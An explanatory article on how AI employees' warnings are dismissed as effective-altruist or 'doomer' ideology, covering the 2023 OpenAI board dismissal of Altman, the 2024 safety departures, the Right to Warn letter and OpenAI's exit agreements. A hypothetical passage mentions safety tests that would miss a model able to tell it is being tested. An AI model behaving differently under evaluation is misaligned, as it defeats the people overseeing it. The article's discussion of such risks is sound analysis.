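# Dismissing AI employees' warnings as effective-altruist or "doomer" ideology

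## Who is called an effective altruist or a doomer

Employees of artificial intelligence companies sometimes warn the public or a government that their employer, or the technology it builds, is dangerous. A common reply is that these employees are effective altruists or "doomers" who speak from that outlook rather than from evidence. This reply came into wide use in November 2023, after the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. The newsletter Platformer reported that week, in *OpenAI's alignment problem*, that two of the directors had worked in the effective altruism movement.

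Critics were still making the same reply three years later. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*, described a memo circulating in the White House in September 2026. In it, a political adviser to President Trump wrote that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the people who built the movement's network.

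An insider warning is a public or official statement by a current or former employee or director of an AI company that the company's conduct or technology is dangerous. The ideology charge is the claim that such a warning deserves little weight because it comes from a shared worldview. The charge has some force because the people who make it often point to real connections. But they use labels such as "effective altruist" and "doomer" loosely, and these labels do not all refer to the same people.

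### The labels

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. The name dates from 2011, and the philosophers most closely associated with it are Peter Singer, Toby Ord and William MacAskill. Its members compare causes by how many individuals a problem affects, how little money already goes to it, and how much additional money would help. This has led them to work on malaria, lead poisoning, factory farming, pandemics and, for part of the movement, the possibility that AI will cause a catastrophe. Coefficient Giving (2025), a major funder of these causes, lists among its achievements a malaria vaccine trial, health grants that it credits with saving over 100,000 lives, better conditions for more than three billion farm animals, and early support for AI safety research. An ordinary effective altruist might give a tenth of their salary to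 malaria charities and never think about AI.

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Its defenders argue that future people matter as much as living ones, that there may be far more of them, and that people today can affect how their lives go. Many effective altruists are longtermists, but neither view requires the other. Elon Musk has never formally joined EA, but he called MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, a book that defends longtermism, "a close match for my philosophy". Fear of AI doesn't depend on longtermism either, because a machine that might kill everyone within twenty years would threaten people alive today.

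The rationalist community formed around a group of blogs, chiefly LessWrong, which Eliezer Yudkowsky launched in 2009. Its members study probability, cognitive bias and how to reason better. They also often discuss AI risk, since Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, and published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares in 2025. But a person can read LessWrong for the essays on probability, give nothing to charity and expect AI to turn out well.

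"Doomer" began as internet slang for people with a bleak view of overpopulation, oil supplies or the climate. In arguments about AI, it is a usually hostile label for someone who thinks advanced AI may well kill or disempower humanity. Effective accelerationists, who want technological progress without restrictions, apply it to their opponents. *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, a 2026 Philadelphia Inquirer article, reports that political groups with money from Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump do the same. People can hold this view of AI without belonging to any movement. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had spent decades in academic neural-network research before effective altruism had a name, are among the best-known people who think AI might end in catastrophe.

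"Doomer" can describe people with very different views, so the word conveys little more than that someone worries about AI. Trump's allies cast Amodei as the face of "doomerism", according to Curi and Caputo, although he has promoted the benefits of AI and runs Anthropic, which builds it. The word also fits the more than 100 people who protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading in November 2026. They demanded a ban on using AI to build still more powerful AI. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that many researchers he knows think Anthropic "is the most likely company to get everyone killed".

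### How the community and the companies came to overlap

EA donors and advisers took an interest in AI well before it was a large industry, and some of them decided that the place to reduce the danger was inside the companies. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), from 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that came out of the movement, calls a job at a leading AI company "an important option to consider" for a person who wants to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. It argues that much of the safety work happens there and that staff have better models, more computing power and more information than outsiders do. It also gives serious reasons not to take such a job, since most jobs at these companies speed up the technology, and colleagues, salaries and shares can wear down a person's sense of the risk. It advises readers who do take one to be willing to leave, and says that if they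 see something really harmful they can consider "organising internal complaints, whistleblowing, or even resigning". Anyone who followed this advice started the job knowing that they might one day have to give a warning, which a critic can fairly call a predisposition.

Funders with ties to EA also backed OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI. For most of its history, Open Philanthropy worked mainly as outsourced staff for the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, according to *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025). Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) says that its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement and, with one other director, oversee the company's safety and governance work.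 In 2021 seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has given large sums to EA and rationalist causes, led its first big investment round, worth $124 million, and Moskovitz also invested (Anthropic, 2021). Sam Bankman-Fried, then one of EA's best-known supporters and later convicted of fraud, led the next round. Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, the researchers and policy experts who work on preventing harm from advanced AI, and Nolan reports that many also came from EA. The company now employs more than 5,000 people.

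In Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*, Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and critic of both EA and rationalism, argues from this history that governments should stop listening to doomers, because they founded and funded the companies now racing to build the technology they fear. The investments are a matter of record, though Torres also describes Amodei as an effective altruist, which Amodei denies. The history gives less support to the inference that these people's reports about the problem are unreliable because they helped to cause it, since people who helped to build something often know where it is weak.

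In their early years, AI companies filled many of their safety jobs with people who already worried about AI, a group that overlaps with EA. It is therefore not very surprising when a safety researcher knows people in EA or once held a grant from an EA donor.

### Five grades of community tie

There are at least five kinds of community tie, or link between a person and the EA or AI safety community, though critics often speak as if there were only one. They differ a good deal in what they reveal about a person's evidence, meaning the documents, test results and conversations behind a warning.

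The plainest sign that someone is an effective altruist is that they call themselves one. This reveals something about their values and suggests that they met the arguments about AI risk early, perhaps before they had worked with the technology, but it doesn't show what they saw at work. The absence of the label is even less informative, because people now have reason to avoid it. Bankman-Fried's fraud badly damaged EA's reputation, and a post on the movement's own forum, *The soul of EA is in trouble*, describes a "tidal wave" of people who once identified as effective altruists and now describe themselves only as working on AI safety. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, who is Dario Amodei's sister and is married to Karnofsky, told *Wired* in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology." That may be entirely sincere, but her other connections to the movement are very close, which shows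 how little can be concluded from the way people describe themselves.

Funding from the movement can give researchers a motive to find AI risk serious, if their next grant depends on it looking serious. The strength of that motive depends on whether the funding is current and how much of the person's income it makes up. But the movement's money has gone to a wide range of recipients. Open Philanthropy has given grants to the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, to a laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, for computing time, and to OpenAI itself. Staff at AI companies also usually have an opposing financial interest. 80,000 Hours warns that pay and shares can make it harder to think objectively about risk and can keep people in jobs they believe they should leave. Anyone who discounts a warning because of a past grant should also discount reassurances from employees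 who currently hold company shares.

Employment at an EA organisation is a stronger tie, because it means years spent on a particular set of arguments. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, for example, recounts in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) that he joined Open Philanthropy full-time in 2019 and came to lead a team that examined hypotheses which someone there had summed up as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". He moved to Anthropic in November 2025. If someone with that background later forecast disaster, the forecast would owe much to thinking done before they joined the company. But people who worked for these organisations often published their views at the time, so a sceptical reader can compare what they believed before joining a company with what they say after leaving it.

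Friendships are a poor guide to people's opinions, though they can help show whether several people giving the same warning may be repeating one person's account. Open Philanthropy disclosed in 2017 that OpenAI researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Daniela Amodei. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, was a friend of Daniela's and also spent time at the house, according to a *Wall Street Journal* account that To Vima republished. In November 2023 Brockman resigned in solidarity with Altman, against the directors whom critics were calling effective altruists, although a test based on friendships would have put him in the same camp as those directors.

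The weakest tie to the community is sharing its view of AI risk. A reader of the warning already knows that the person holds this view, so pointing it out adds nothing. If belief alone made someone a member, nobody could warn of catastrophe from outside the community. Even Altman would have counted as a member in 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI. Torres quotes him as saying that year that AI would "most likely sort of lead to the end of the world". When someone came to the view can matter a good deal, since a person who grew worried on the job may have seen something there.

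### What an insider warning contains

How much any of these ties should count also depends on what the person is claiming. Suppose an engineer named Ruiz resigns from an AI company and publishes a letter that includes the following three sentences, which represent the kinds of claims that real warnings contain.

"The company released its new model on 3 March, six days before it received the outside safety report that its own policy requires." This claim about the company's conduct can be checked against the release date and the date on the report. Ruiz's friends and donors might give an investigator a reason to ask for the documents before believing her, but they have no bearing on either date, so they no longer matter once the investigator has the documents.

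Ruiz is making a professional judgment about current safety work when she says, "Our tests for deception would miss any model that can tell it is being tested." No single document settles it, but another specialist can examine the tests, run them again and disagree. Her background may well affect her judgment, and it may also be why she is good at finding deception. People who have spent years thinking about deceptive machines will look for that failure first and may set a stricter standard for ruling it out.

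"If the companies carry on like this, AI will probably kill most people within twenty years" is a forecast of catastrophe. It rests on a chain of assumptions about how fast the technology will improve, how it will behave and how governments will respond, and nobody can look up whether it is right. People tend to pick up such assumptions from those around them, so a shared community can influence forecasts like this more than other kinds of claims.

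Warnings from AI employees usually combine several kinds of claim. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026, both complained about how the companies behave and predicted where that behaviour might lead. A critic who finds the prediction far-fetched may be right, but that doesn't answer the complaint about the companies' behaviour.

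Shared ties can weaken corroboration, the extra support that a claim gains when another source reports it. If four of Ruiz's former colleagues repeat her forecast, and all five learned it from the same essays, the other four may add very little. They add a lot if each of them saw the dates for themselves, whatever they have read. Discounting a warning means giving it less weight because of facts about the person who gives it, and it can be reasonable. Substitution means using a label for the speaker instead of answering what the speaker said. A company spokesman who replies that Ruiz is an effective altruist with a grudge, and then produces the safety report with its date, has discounted her warning but also answered it. If he only calls her an effective altruist, he has substituted the label for an explanation of the six days.

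## The 2023 OpenAI board crisis and the first use of the charge

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023. In *OpenAI announces leadership transition* (OpenAI, 2023), the board said that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this hindered its ability to do its job.

Until that day the board had six members. Altman, Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, worked for the company. The three outside directors, who held no shares in it, were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. Sutskever and the three outside directors made the decision. The board governed a nonprofit that controlled the business behind ChatGPT. The nonprofit's mission was to ensure that artificial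 general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

The dismissal lasted less than a week. Platformer reported that by Monday more than 95 per cent of employees had signed a letter threatening to quit unless Altman and Brockman came back. Sutskever signed it too, and wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. On 21 November the company agreed to rehire Altman. Toner and McCauley left the board, while D'Angelo stayed with two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers.

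The board's one-sentence reason was an insider warning about Altman's conduct. It accused him of dishonesty, but the directors published no documents and gave no examples, so the public did not know what he was supposed to have been dishonest about. Sutskever told staff that Altman's removal was necessary to make sure that OpenAI built AGI that benefits humanity, and some of them took this to mean that the board thought the company was moving too fast. Then the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told employees that the decision had nothing to do with malfeasance or safety. Emmett Shear, whom the board had brought in as interim chief executive, also denied that it was about "any specific disagreement on safety".

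### How critics explained the dismissal

Within days, critics gave their own reason for the dismissal. In *OpenAI's Board Set Back the Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla blamed the directors' "religion" of effective altruism and said its misapplication could have delayed benefits such as free doctors for everyone. He quoted Toner's title and added that fancy titles can give people a false sense that they understand how innovation works. The Information, which published the article, disclosed that Khosla's firm was an investor in OpenAI. The dismissal had made the value of his shares uncertain. A week earlier, he had been more relaxed about how AI companies govern themselves, telling a conference that people "get hung up on structure".

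Khosla's stake is a reason to discount his view of the directors' motives, but his separate complaint about their competence has held up better.

The Daily Beast's *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI’s Sam Altman Firing Fiasco* made the fullest version of the charge. It argued that the board's talk of candour must have been a pretext, because Lightcap had ruled out malfeasance. According to the article, the directors all believed that superintelligent AI might wipe out humanity, and so the dismissal "was not about misconduct; it was about ideology". This was a reasonable suspicion in a week when the board would not explain itself. But Lightcap had also called the affair "a breakdown in communication between Sam and the board", which is close to what the board had said. The article also concedes that Altman worried about AI risk too. That shared worry can't explain why the board dismissed him,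 although a disagreement about how fast to go might.

Others were more careful. Roberts (2023), in *OpenAI’s crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*, a Fortune newsletter, thought it hard to know how much the movement had contributed. Roberts quoted Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, who put his accusation in the conditional: "if this is really some EA, decel, AI safety coup", then the board had destroyed $80 billion of value. ("Decel" is slang for a person who wants to slow technology down.)

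Semafor's *The AI industry turns against its favorite philosophy* (2023) criticised effective altruism mainly for its isolation. Its members, the reporter argued, talked mostly to each other and made little use of existing expertise, and an early report indicated that the directors had not thought they needed advice from lawyers or communications specialists before acting. The article also quoted criticism from a supporter, the EA donor and early Anthropic investor Jaan Tallinn, who said that the crisis "highlights the fragility of voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes" and that the world should not rely on them. Tallinn was doubting whether such a board could hold a chief executive to account, and a person could accept everything he said and still believe what the directors had said about OpenAI's chief executive.

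People at OpenAI were suspicious of effective altruism before the board dismissed Altman, and during the crisis that suspicion became a public charge. According to the Wall Street Journal, effective altruism had loomed over the politics of the board and the company for months, particularly after Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction, and some of the fears centred on Toner.

### How close the directors were to effective altruism

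Shortly before the crisis, an OpenAI spokesperson told the technology news site VentureBeat that "none of our board members are effective altruists". The spokesperson added that the outside directors' dealings with the movement concerned AI safety or were meant "to offer the perspective of someone not closely involved in the group". The first statement may well have been true if an effective altruist is someone who accepts the label, but the second is hard to reconcile with what Semafor found about two of the four directors who later dismissed Altman.

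Toner had the strongest tie under the five grades set out earlier, because she had worked at Open Philanthropy and several other organisations linked to EA. She also had a funding tie through Open Philanthropy's support for her think tank.

McCauley's connection was about as close. She sat on the board of Effective Ventures, one of the movement's central institutions, and MacAskill had named her that year among a small group of "senior figures". She and Toner were both directors of the Centre for the Governance of AI, another EA-linked body. Board members are responsible for what a charity does, even though the role isn't a job, so "not closely involved" describes her poorly.

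D'Angelo's ties to EA were much weaker. He had worked with Moskovitz at Facebook in its early years and sat on the board of Moskovitz's software company, Asana. He had also repeatedly voiced concerns about AI like those common in EA. Plenty of Silicon Valley executives could be linked to the movement through similar business friendships and beliefs.

The only evidence linking Sutskever to the movement was his serious concern about the dangers of advanced AI. He once had an artist make a wooden effigy of an "unaligned" AI, meaning one that does not pursue human goals, and then set it on fire. Roberts could not tell whether Sutskever belonged to the movement. Sutskever had co-founded OpenAI and, unlike the outside directors, had a financial stake in it.

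These differences matter because Toner and McCauley were two of six directors and could not have removed Altman by themselves. They needed D'Angelo and Sutskever, whose links to EA were weak or consisted only of an opinion about AI. Anyone who claims that the movement seized OpenAI has to explain why those two went along.

OpenAI later used the connections it had played down. Musk, who had co-founded the company and now owned a competitor, sued it in 2024 for abandoning its charitable purpose, and his lawyers questioned Sutskever under oath on 1 October 2025. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* shows OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, then asking about Toner's association with Open Philanthropy, Open Philanthropy's with Karnofsky, Karnofsky's marriage to Daniela Amodei, and the Amodeis' positions at Anthropic. Sutskever's lawyer objected that this was a waste of time. Eddy was building a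 case that Toner had a conflict of interest in favour of Anthropic, a competitor, which is a more specific charge than ideology and can be tested against evidence.

### What the directors acted on

Much more is now known about the directors' reasons than in November 2023. Within a month of Altman's firing, the Washington Post reported that a few senior leaders had gone to the board that autumn and described him as psychologically abusive and a cause of chaos and delays. Sutskever's testimony later showed how the complaints reached the directors.

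Sutskever said he had been considering Altman's removal for "at least a year", but that it was not feasible until enough directors had left that most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he had discussed it "for a long time" with Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. Toner said in video testimony that a starting point was Sutskever's approach to her with his concerns, according to the Associated Press report *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). Sutskever had not dealt with Toner or McCauley often that year. The effort to remove Altman therefore appears to have begun with Sutskever, the director with the weakest tie to effective altruism, who took it to those with the strongest ties.

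The outside directors then asked Sutskever for evidence, a request he thought most likely came from D'Angelo. He wrote a 52-page memo and on its first page accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. He sent it only to the outside directors, in a disappearing email, because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions he would "find a way to make them disappear".

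The memo was weaker than its length suggests, because Sutskever relied on Murati for much of it and the two are not independent witnesses for those parts. Most or all of the screenshots came from her. Sutskever wrote that Y Combinator, the start-up investor that Altman used to run, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from Lightcap, and he never asked Lightcap about it. He also did not speak to several other people he named in the memo as witnesses. "It didn't occur to me," he told Eddy, and he said that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this". He did have some first-hand knowledge, for instance that Altman had told him and another senior researcher conflicting things about how the company would be run.

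Murati has since given her own account in recorded testimony in *Musk v. OpenAI*. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reported her testimony that Altman was at times deceptive with her and others, and that he was given to "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that, according to Murati, Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviewed models for safety before release. She did not believe he was telling the truth. Neither report describes Murati as an effective altruist. She now runs a rival AI company, which gives her a commercial reason to think badly of Altman.

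The outside directors could also draw on their own experience with Altman. Toner broke her public silence in May 2024, and Fortune (2024) quoted her as saying that Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented events and in some cases lied outright. She said that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release "on Twitter", that Altman had not told them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and that he had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. In remarks that Gizmodo reported, she recalled that he had an innocent-sounding explanation each time, but that "all four of us who fired him" eventually concluded that they could not believe what he told them.

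At the trial McCauley testified to "buckets of concerns", including lies and resistance to oversight, and The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported her saying that other people at the company were copying the dishonesty. Shivon Zilis, a former director from outside the EA circle, supported the complaint about ChatGPT. She said that the board had "voiced extreme concern" that it was released without any communication to them. Zilis is not a neutral witness, since she works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, but effective altruism does not explain her testimony.

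The closest thing to an outside investigation supports the same conclusion. After Altman's return, a committee of Taylor and Summers interviewed several law firms and chose WilmerHale to review the affair (OpenAI, 2023). The firm examined more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale found that the decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security" or the pace of development. It found that the decision arose from a breakdown in trust and that the board's original public statement had given its reasons accurately. This contradicts the claim that the board's complaint about candour was a pretext, and OpenAI published it after endorsing Altman, when it had no wish to flatter the people who dismissed him.

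According to the same summary, the directors acted quickly, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to answer. It found that they were within their rights, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The published findings are the committee's summary of the firm's work, and OpenAI had a commercial interest in assuring its customers that the dismissal had nothing to do with dangerous products. Murati's testimony about the skipped review suggests that candour and safety were harder to separate than the summary implies. A director with no concerns about the model itself could still be alarmed to hear that the chief executive had given a false account of how it passed review.

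The courtroom evidence needs care because Musk wanted Altman out of OpenAI and his lawyers chose what the jury saw. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported that they used testimony from Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack Altman's credibility, and according to DW they cited seven former OpenAI officials who had called him untrustworthy. Altman denied it, saying "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." But Sutskever had little to gain from helping Musk. He testified that he still had a financial interest in OpenAI, that its value had risen since he left, and that the company was probably paying his legal fees. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the jury found Musk had sued too late, and that the judge adopted the verdict and dismissed the claims. No court has therefore decided whether the directors' complaints were true.

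### Where a shared worldview helps to explain the decision

A director can object to a chief executive who misinforms the board without holding any view about superintelligence. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified for Musk as a paid expert on nonprofits. He was asked to assume that Altman had released a model without a safety review and falsely told others that none was required. Schizer said that no board could accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. He also thought it unacceptable for a chief executive to give a board incomplete or unreliable information. When OpenAI's lawyer objected that he knew nothing about AI technology, Schizer replied that he didn't need to.

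But distrust of Altman alone does not explain why the directors dismissed him. Murati had made many of the same complaints, yet she wanted him to remain chief executive and pressed the directors for a fuller justification after they removed him. The directors' outlook probably did affect their decision. McCauley testified that doubts about the board's oversight were growing at a time when "the stakes [for AI safety] were going to get a lot higher". Anyone who expects AI to become extremely dangerous will tolerate less from the person in charge of building it. But OpenAI's own mission required its directors to consider the stakes for humanity, so it is hard to tell how far McCauley was acting on effective altruism rather than doing her job as a director.

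The secrecy and haste have simpler explanations. Sutskever feared what Altman would do if he found out, and he thought the process was rushed because the directors were "inexperienced" in board matters. This supports Khosla's complaint that they were out of their depth, but not his talk of religion.

The best evidence that ideology mattered comes from after the dismissal. Sutskever said that on the Saturday or Sunday, the directors discussed a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He was very unhappy about it, but the other directors were "a lot more supportive", and he recalled Toner as the most supportive. The month before, she had published a paper that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic, which Sutskever thought was close to obviously inappropriate for a director. He had told Altman at one point that he would support her leaving the board.

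This evidence gives a critic good grounds to suspect that Toner trusted Anthropic more than an ordinary director would have, partly because of her background. It is weaker evidence about why she voted to dismiss Altman. Sutskever did not know whether Toner or Anthropic had approached the other first, the talks ended very quickly, and by then the directors needed someone to run a company that had lost both its chief executive and its president.

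Toner made her most notorious remark during the same days. OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. As Sutskever remembered it, Toner answered that it would be consistent. Employees were understandably appalled, and staff held the remark against the board in their letter. But it was a defensible reading of the nonprofit's purpose. Suzy Fulton, a lawyer whom VentureBeat interviewed before the crisis, explained that the directors saw humanity as the beneficiary of the nonprofit, while the for-profit company served its investors. A charity for humanity could in principle do more good by closing its business than by keeping it.

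Thinking that this might be true of OpenAI in November 2023 also required judging that the company might be doing the world more harm than good, and Toner's years in effective altruism may well have made that easier to contemplate. Although Sutskever also feared advanced AI and could imagine extreme circumstances in which the answer would be yes, his answer at that point was "definitely" no. A critic can fairly hold Toner's answer against her judgment as a director, but rejecting her account of Altman on the same ground would be a genetic fallacy, judging a claim by its origin. Whether Altman told the board about ChatGPT before its release does not depend on what she thought OpenAI was for.

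## The 2024 departures and what the departing staff claimed

OpenAI lost many of its safety researchers in the first half of 2024. Several had worked on its superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI far more capable than people. Sutskever and another senior researcher, Jan Leike, had led the team since July 2023. William Saunders left the team in February. In April, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, another member. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, resigned the same month. Sutskever and Leike left in mid-May. OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members, Fortune reported (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*).

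When Sutskever left, he wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI "that is both safe and beneficial", and he gave no warning. Leike at first wrote only "I resigned". A few days later he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Kokotajlo said he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. Saunders replied "no comment" when someone asked why he had left.

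Their ties to effective altruism and the AI safety community varied. Aschenbrenner's were among the closest, because he had worked for the FTX Future Fund, Bankman-Fried's grant-making body, until it collapsed in 2022. Kokotajlo's LessWrong profile lists earlier jobs at AI Impacts and the Center on Long-Term Risk, two research groups with roots in the rationalist and EA communities. He also announced his departure on LessWrong, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers. Leike had held a short fellowship at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, an academic centre close to the movement. Saunders also posted his resignation on LessWrong, which suggests he expected to find interested readers there but reveals little else. The case for calling Sutskever a doomer still rested on his beliefs about AI.

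### How critics used the label

Axios' *Doomers have lost the AI fight*, published the week Sutskever left, described him as OpenAI's last influential leader known to question Altman's push to release AI quickly. It treated his exit as part of a wider defeat for the doomers, whose scenarios looked "increasingly far-fetched" now that the public had seen the limits of AI tools. This was a criticism of forecasts about AI, but Sutskever had not made a forecast when he resigned.

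The economist Tyler Cowen went further in a Bloomberg column, republished as The Irish Times' *To make artificial intelligence safer, use it more* (2024), writing that May 2024 would be remembered as the month "the AI safety movement died". He traced the movement to effective altruism. His evidence was mostly political. An extract on his blog, Marginal Revolution's *The death of the AI safety movement?* (2024), cites a Senate working group that wanted federal money for AI research and an American lead over China. Cowen may have been right about the mood in Washington, but members of a movement that loses political support can still be telling the truth about their employer.

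Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied to Leike that such urgency about controlling superhuman AI "reveals an extremely distorted view of reality", and that it was no wonder other people at OpenAI had wanted to marginalise the team. His reason was that nobody had even the beginnings of a design for a system smarter than a house cat. If he was right, OpenAI had less need of a superalignment team, but he didn't address the separate question of whether it had given that team the computing power it promised.

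That summer, Goldman (2024) reported in *Exodus at OpenAI* that LeCun and two other prominent AI researchers, Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li, thought the danger to humanity was overhyped and AGI was decades away. They also complained that much of the research on this danger came from people and organisations with funding linked to effective altruism, and feared that the research would lead to laws that stifle innovation.

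OpenAI itself did not use the label. Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and wrote that the company needed to "keep elevating" its safety work. Their reply was more courteous than LeCun's, but neither addressed the complaint about computing power.

### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Seven gave their names, including Kokotajlo and Saunders, and six stayed anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Hinton, Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

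The signatories argued that AI companies know a lot about the risks of their systems and have little obligation to share it. Employees could tell the public, but confidentiality agreements stop them. Ordinary whistleblower law mostly protects people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks in question are not yet regulated. The signatories asked companies to stop using agreements that ban criticism about risk, and to set up an anonymous channel for raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body. They also wanted a culture of open criticism that still protected trade secrets. Their most contentious demand was that companies not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

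The letter mentions human extinction alongside inequality and misinformation, but someone who thinks extinction is impossible could still accept its demands. One signatory, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, said he had nothing he wanted to warn about at his current or former employers. His signature is therefore evidence that he supported the principle, but not of misconduct at DeepMind.

In Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, Casey Newton predicted that people who doubted the danger would take the letter as further proof that "AI doomers" warn without compelling evidence. Newton himself criticized the signatories for giving few details and failing to connect their general worries to particular products and decisions, not for their ideology. He counted one specific allegation from Kokotajlo in the accompanying New York Times interview, about a Microsoft product.

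This was a fair criticism, since readers had little to check. Newton also suggested that the signatories' agreements with their employers might have prevented them from saying more. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher who did not sign the letter, later wrote that the threat of losing money had never affected her decisions, but that confidentiality agreements rule out any criticism based on what a person saw inside a company.

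Joshua Achiam of OpenAI objected to the demand about confidential information. In posts reproduced in *OpenAI #8* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, Achiam wrote that it would give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose secrets on their own judgement. He predicted that product teams would then stop inviting them to sensitive meetings, and that safety would suffer. Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that her colleagues included her in launch discussions, even though they knew she might delay a launch, because they trusted her to be reasonable. The letter's signatories had also accepted that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process, once one existed. Mowshowitz supported most of the letter but still thought this demand went too far.

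Achiam counted himself among "all of us who care about AGI risk", so a critic who sorted people by their fear of AI would have grouped him with the signatories he was criticising.

OpenAI's spokesperson said the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported that the company also pointed to an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a new safety committee led by board members and safety staff. The hotline met part of the signatories' request, but they had also asked for a route to regulators and an independent organisation.

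### The exit agreements

The letter's complaint about bans on criticism was the easiest to check, and documents had already settled most of it when the letter appeared.

OpenAI paid staff partly in units that entitled them to a share of its future profits and could be worth far more than their salaries. The papers staff signed when they joined required them to sign a "general release" within 60 days of leaving or lose their units, including vested units, which they had already earned. The release OpenAI gave them banned them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from revealing that the ban existed, though many people would take a general release to be just a promise not to sue. Piper (2024) reported this on 17 May, after seeing the agreement, in the Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*.

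Kokotajlo had refused to sign. He said he and his wife decided his freedom to speak was worth more than the equity, and that he told OpenAI he considered the policy unethical. The vested equity he risked, which AIWI puts at nearly $2 million, made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. Someone close to the company told Piper they knew of nobody who had refused before him.

Aschenbrenner said that he also refused to sign, and gave up close to $1 million in equity. OpenAI had fired him shortly before that equity was due to vest, so it was offering him something new in return for his signature, whereas it had threatened to take away what Kokotajlo had already earned.

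A sceptic who read only the first reports had some reason for caution, and could reasonably have asked to see the agreement. Kokotajlo had spent years in organisations that worried about AI, and had left OpenAI with a low opinion of it. Piper openly placed herself among "those of us who care deeply about ensuring that AI really does go well".

OpenAI first replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Piper asked whether this was a change of policy, and a spokesperson answered, "This statement reflects reality." The next day Altman acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity. He said he was embarrassed and had not known about it.

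On 22 May Vox published OpenAI documents, including a termination letter signed by Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer. The letter told departing staff that they were "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep their vested units. In a message to staff that leaked to Vox, Kwon said the provision dated from 2019 and took the blame for how long it had lasted.

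The next day, OpenAI sent its former employees a memo, which CNBC saw and described in a report carried by NBC Los Angeles. The company acknowledged that it might have told them they had to sign a non-disparagement provision to keep their units, and promised not to cancel the units or enforce the provision. A spokesperson said, "We're incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now". According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), the release covered a majority of past employees. The main exceptions were people whose agreements also stopped OpenAI from criticising them.

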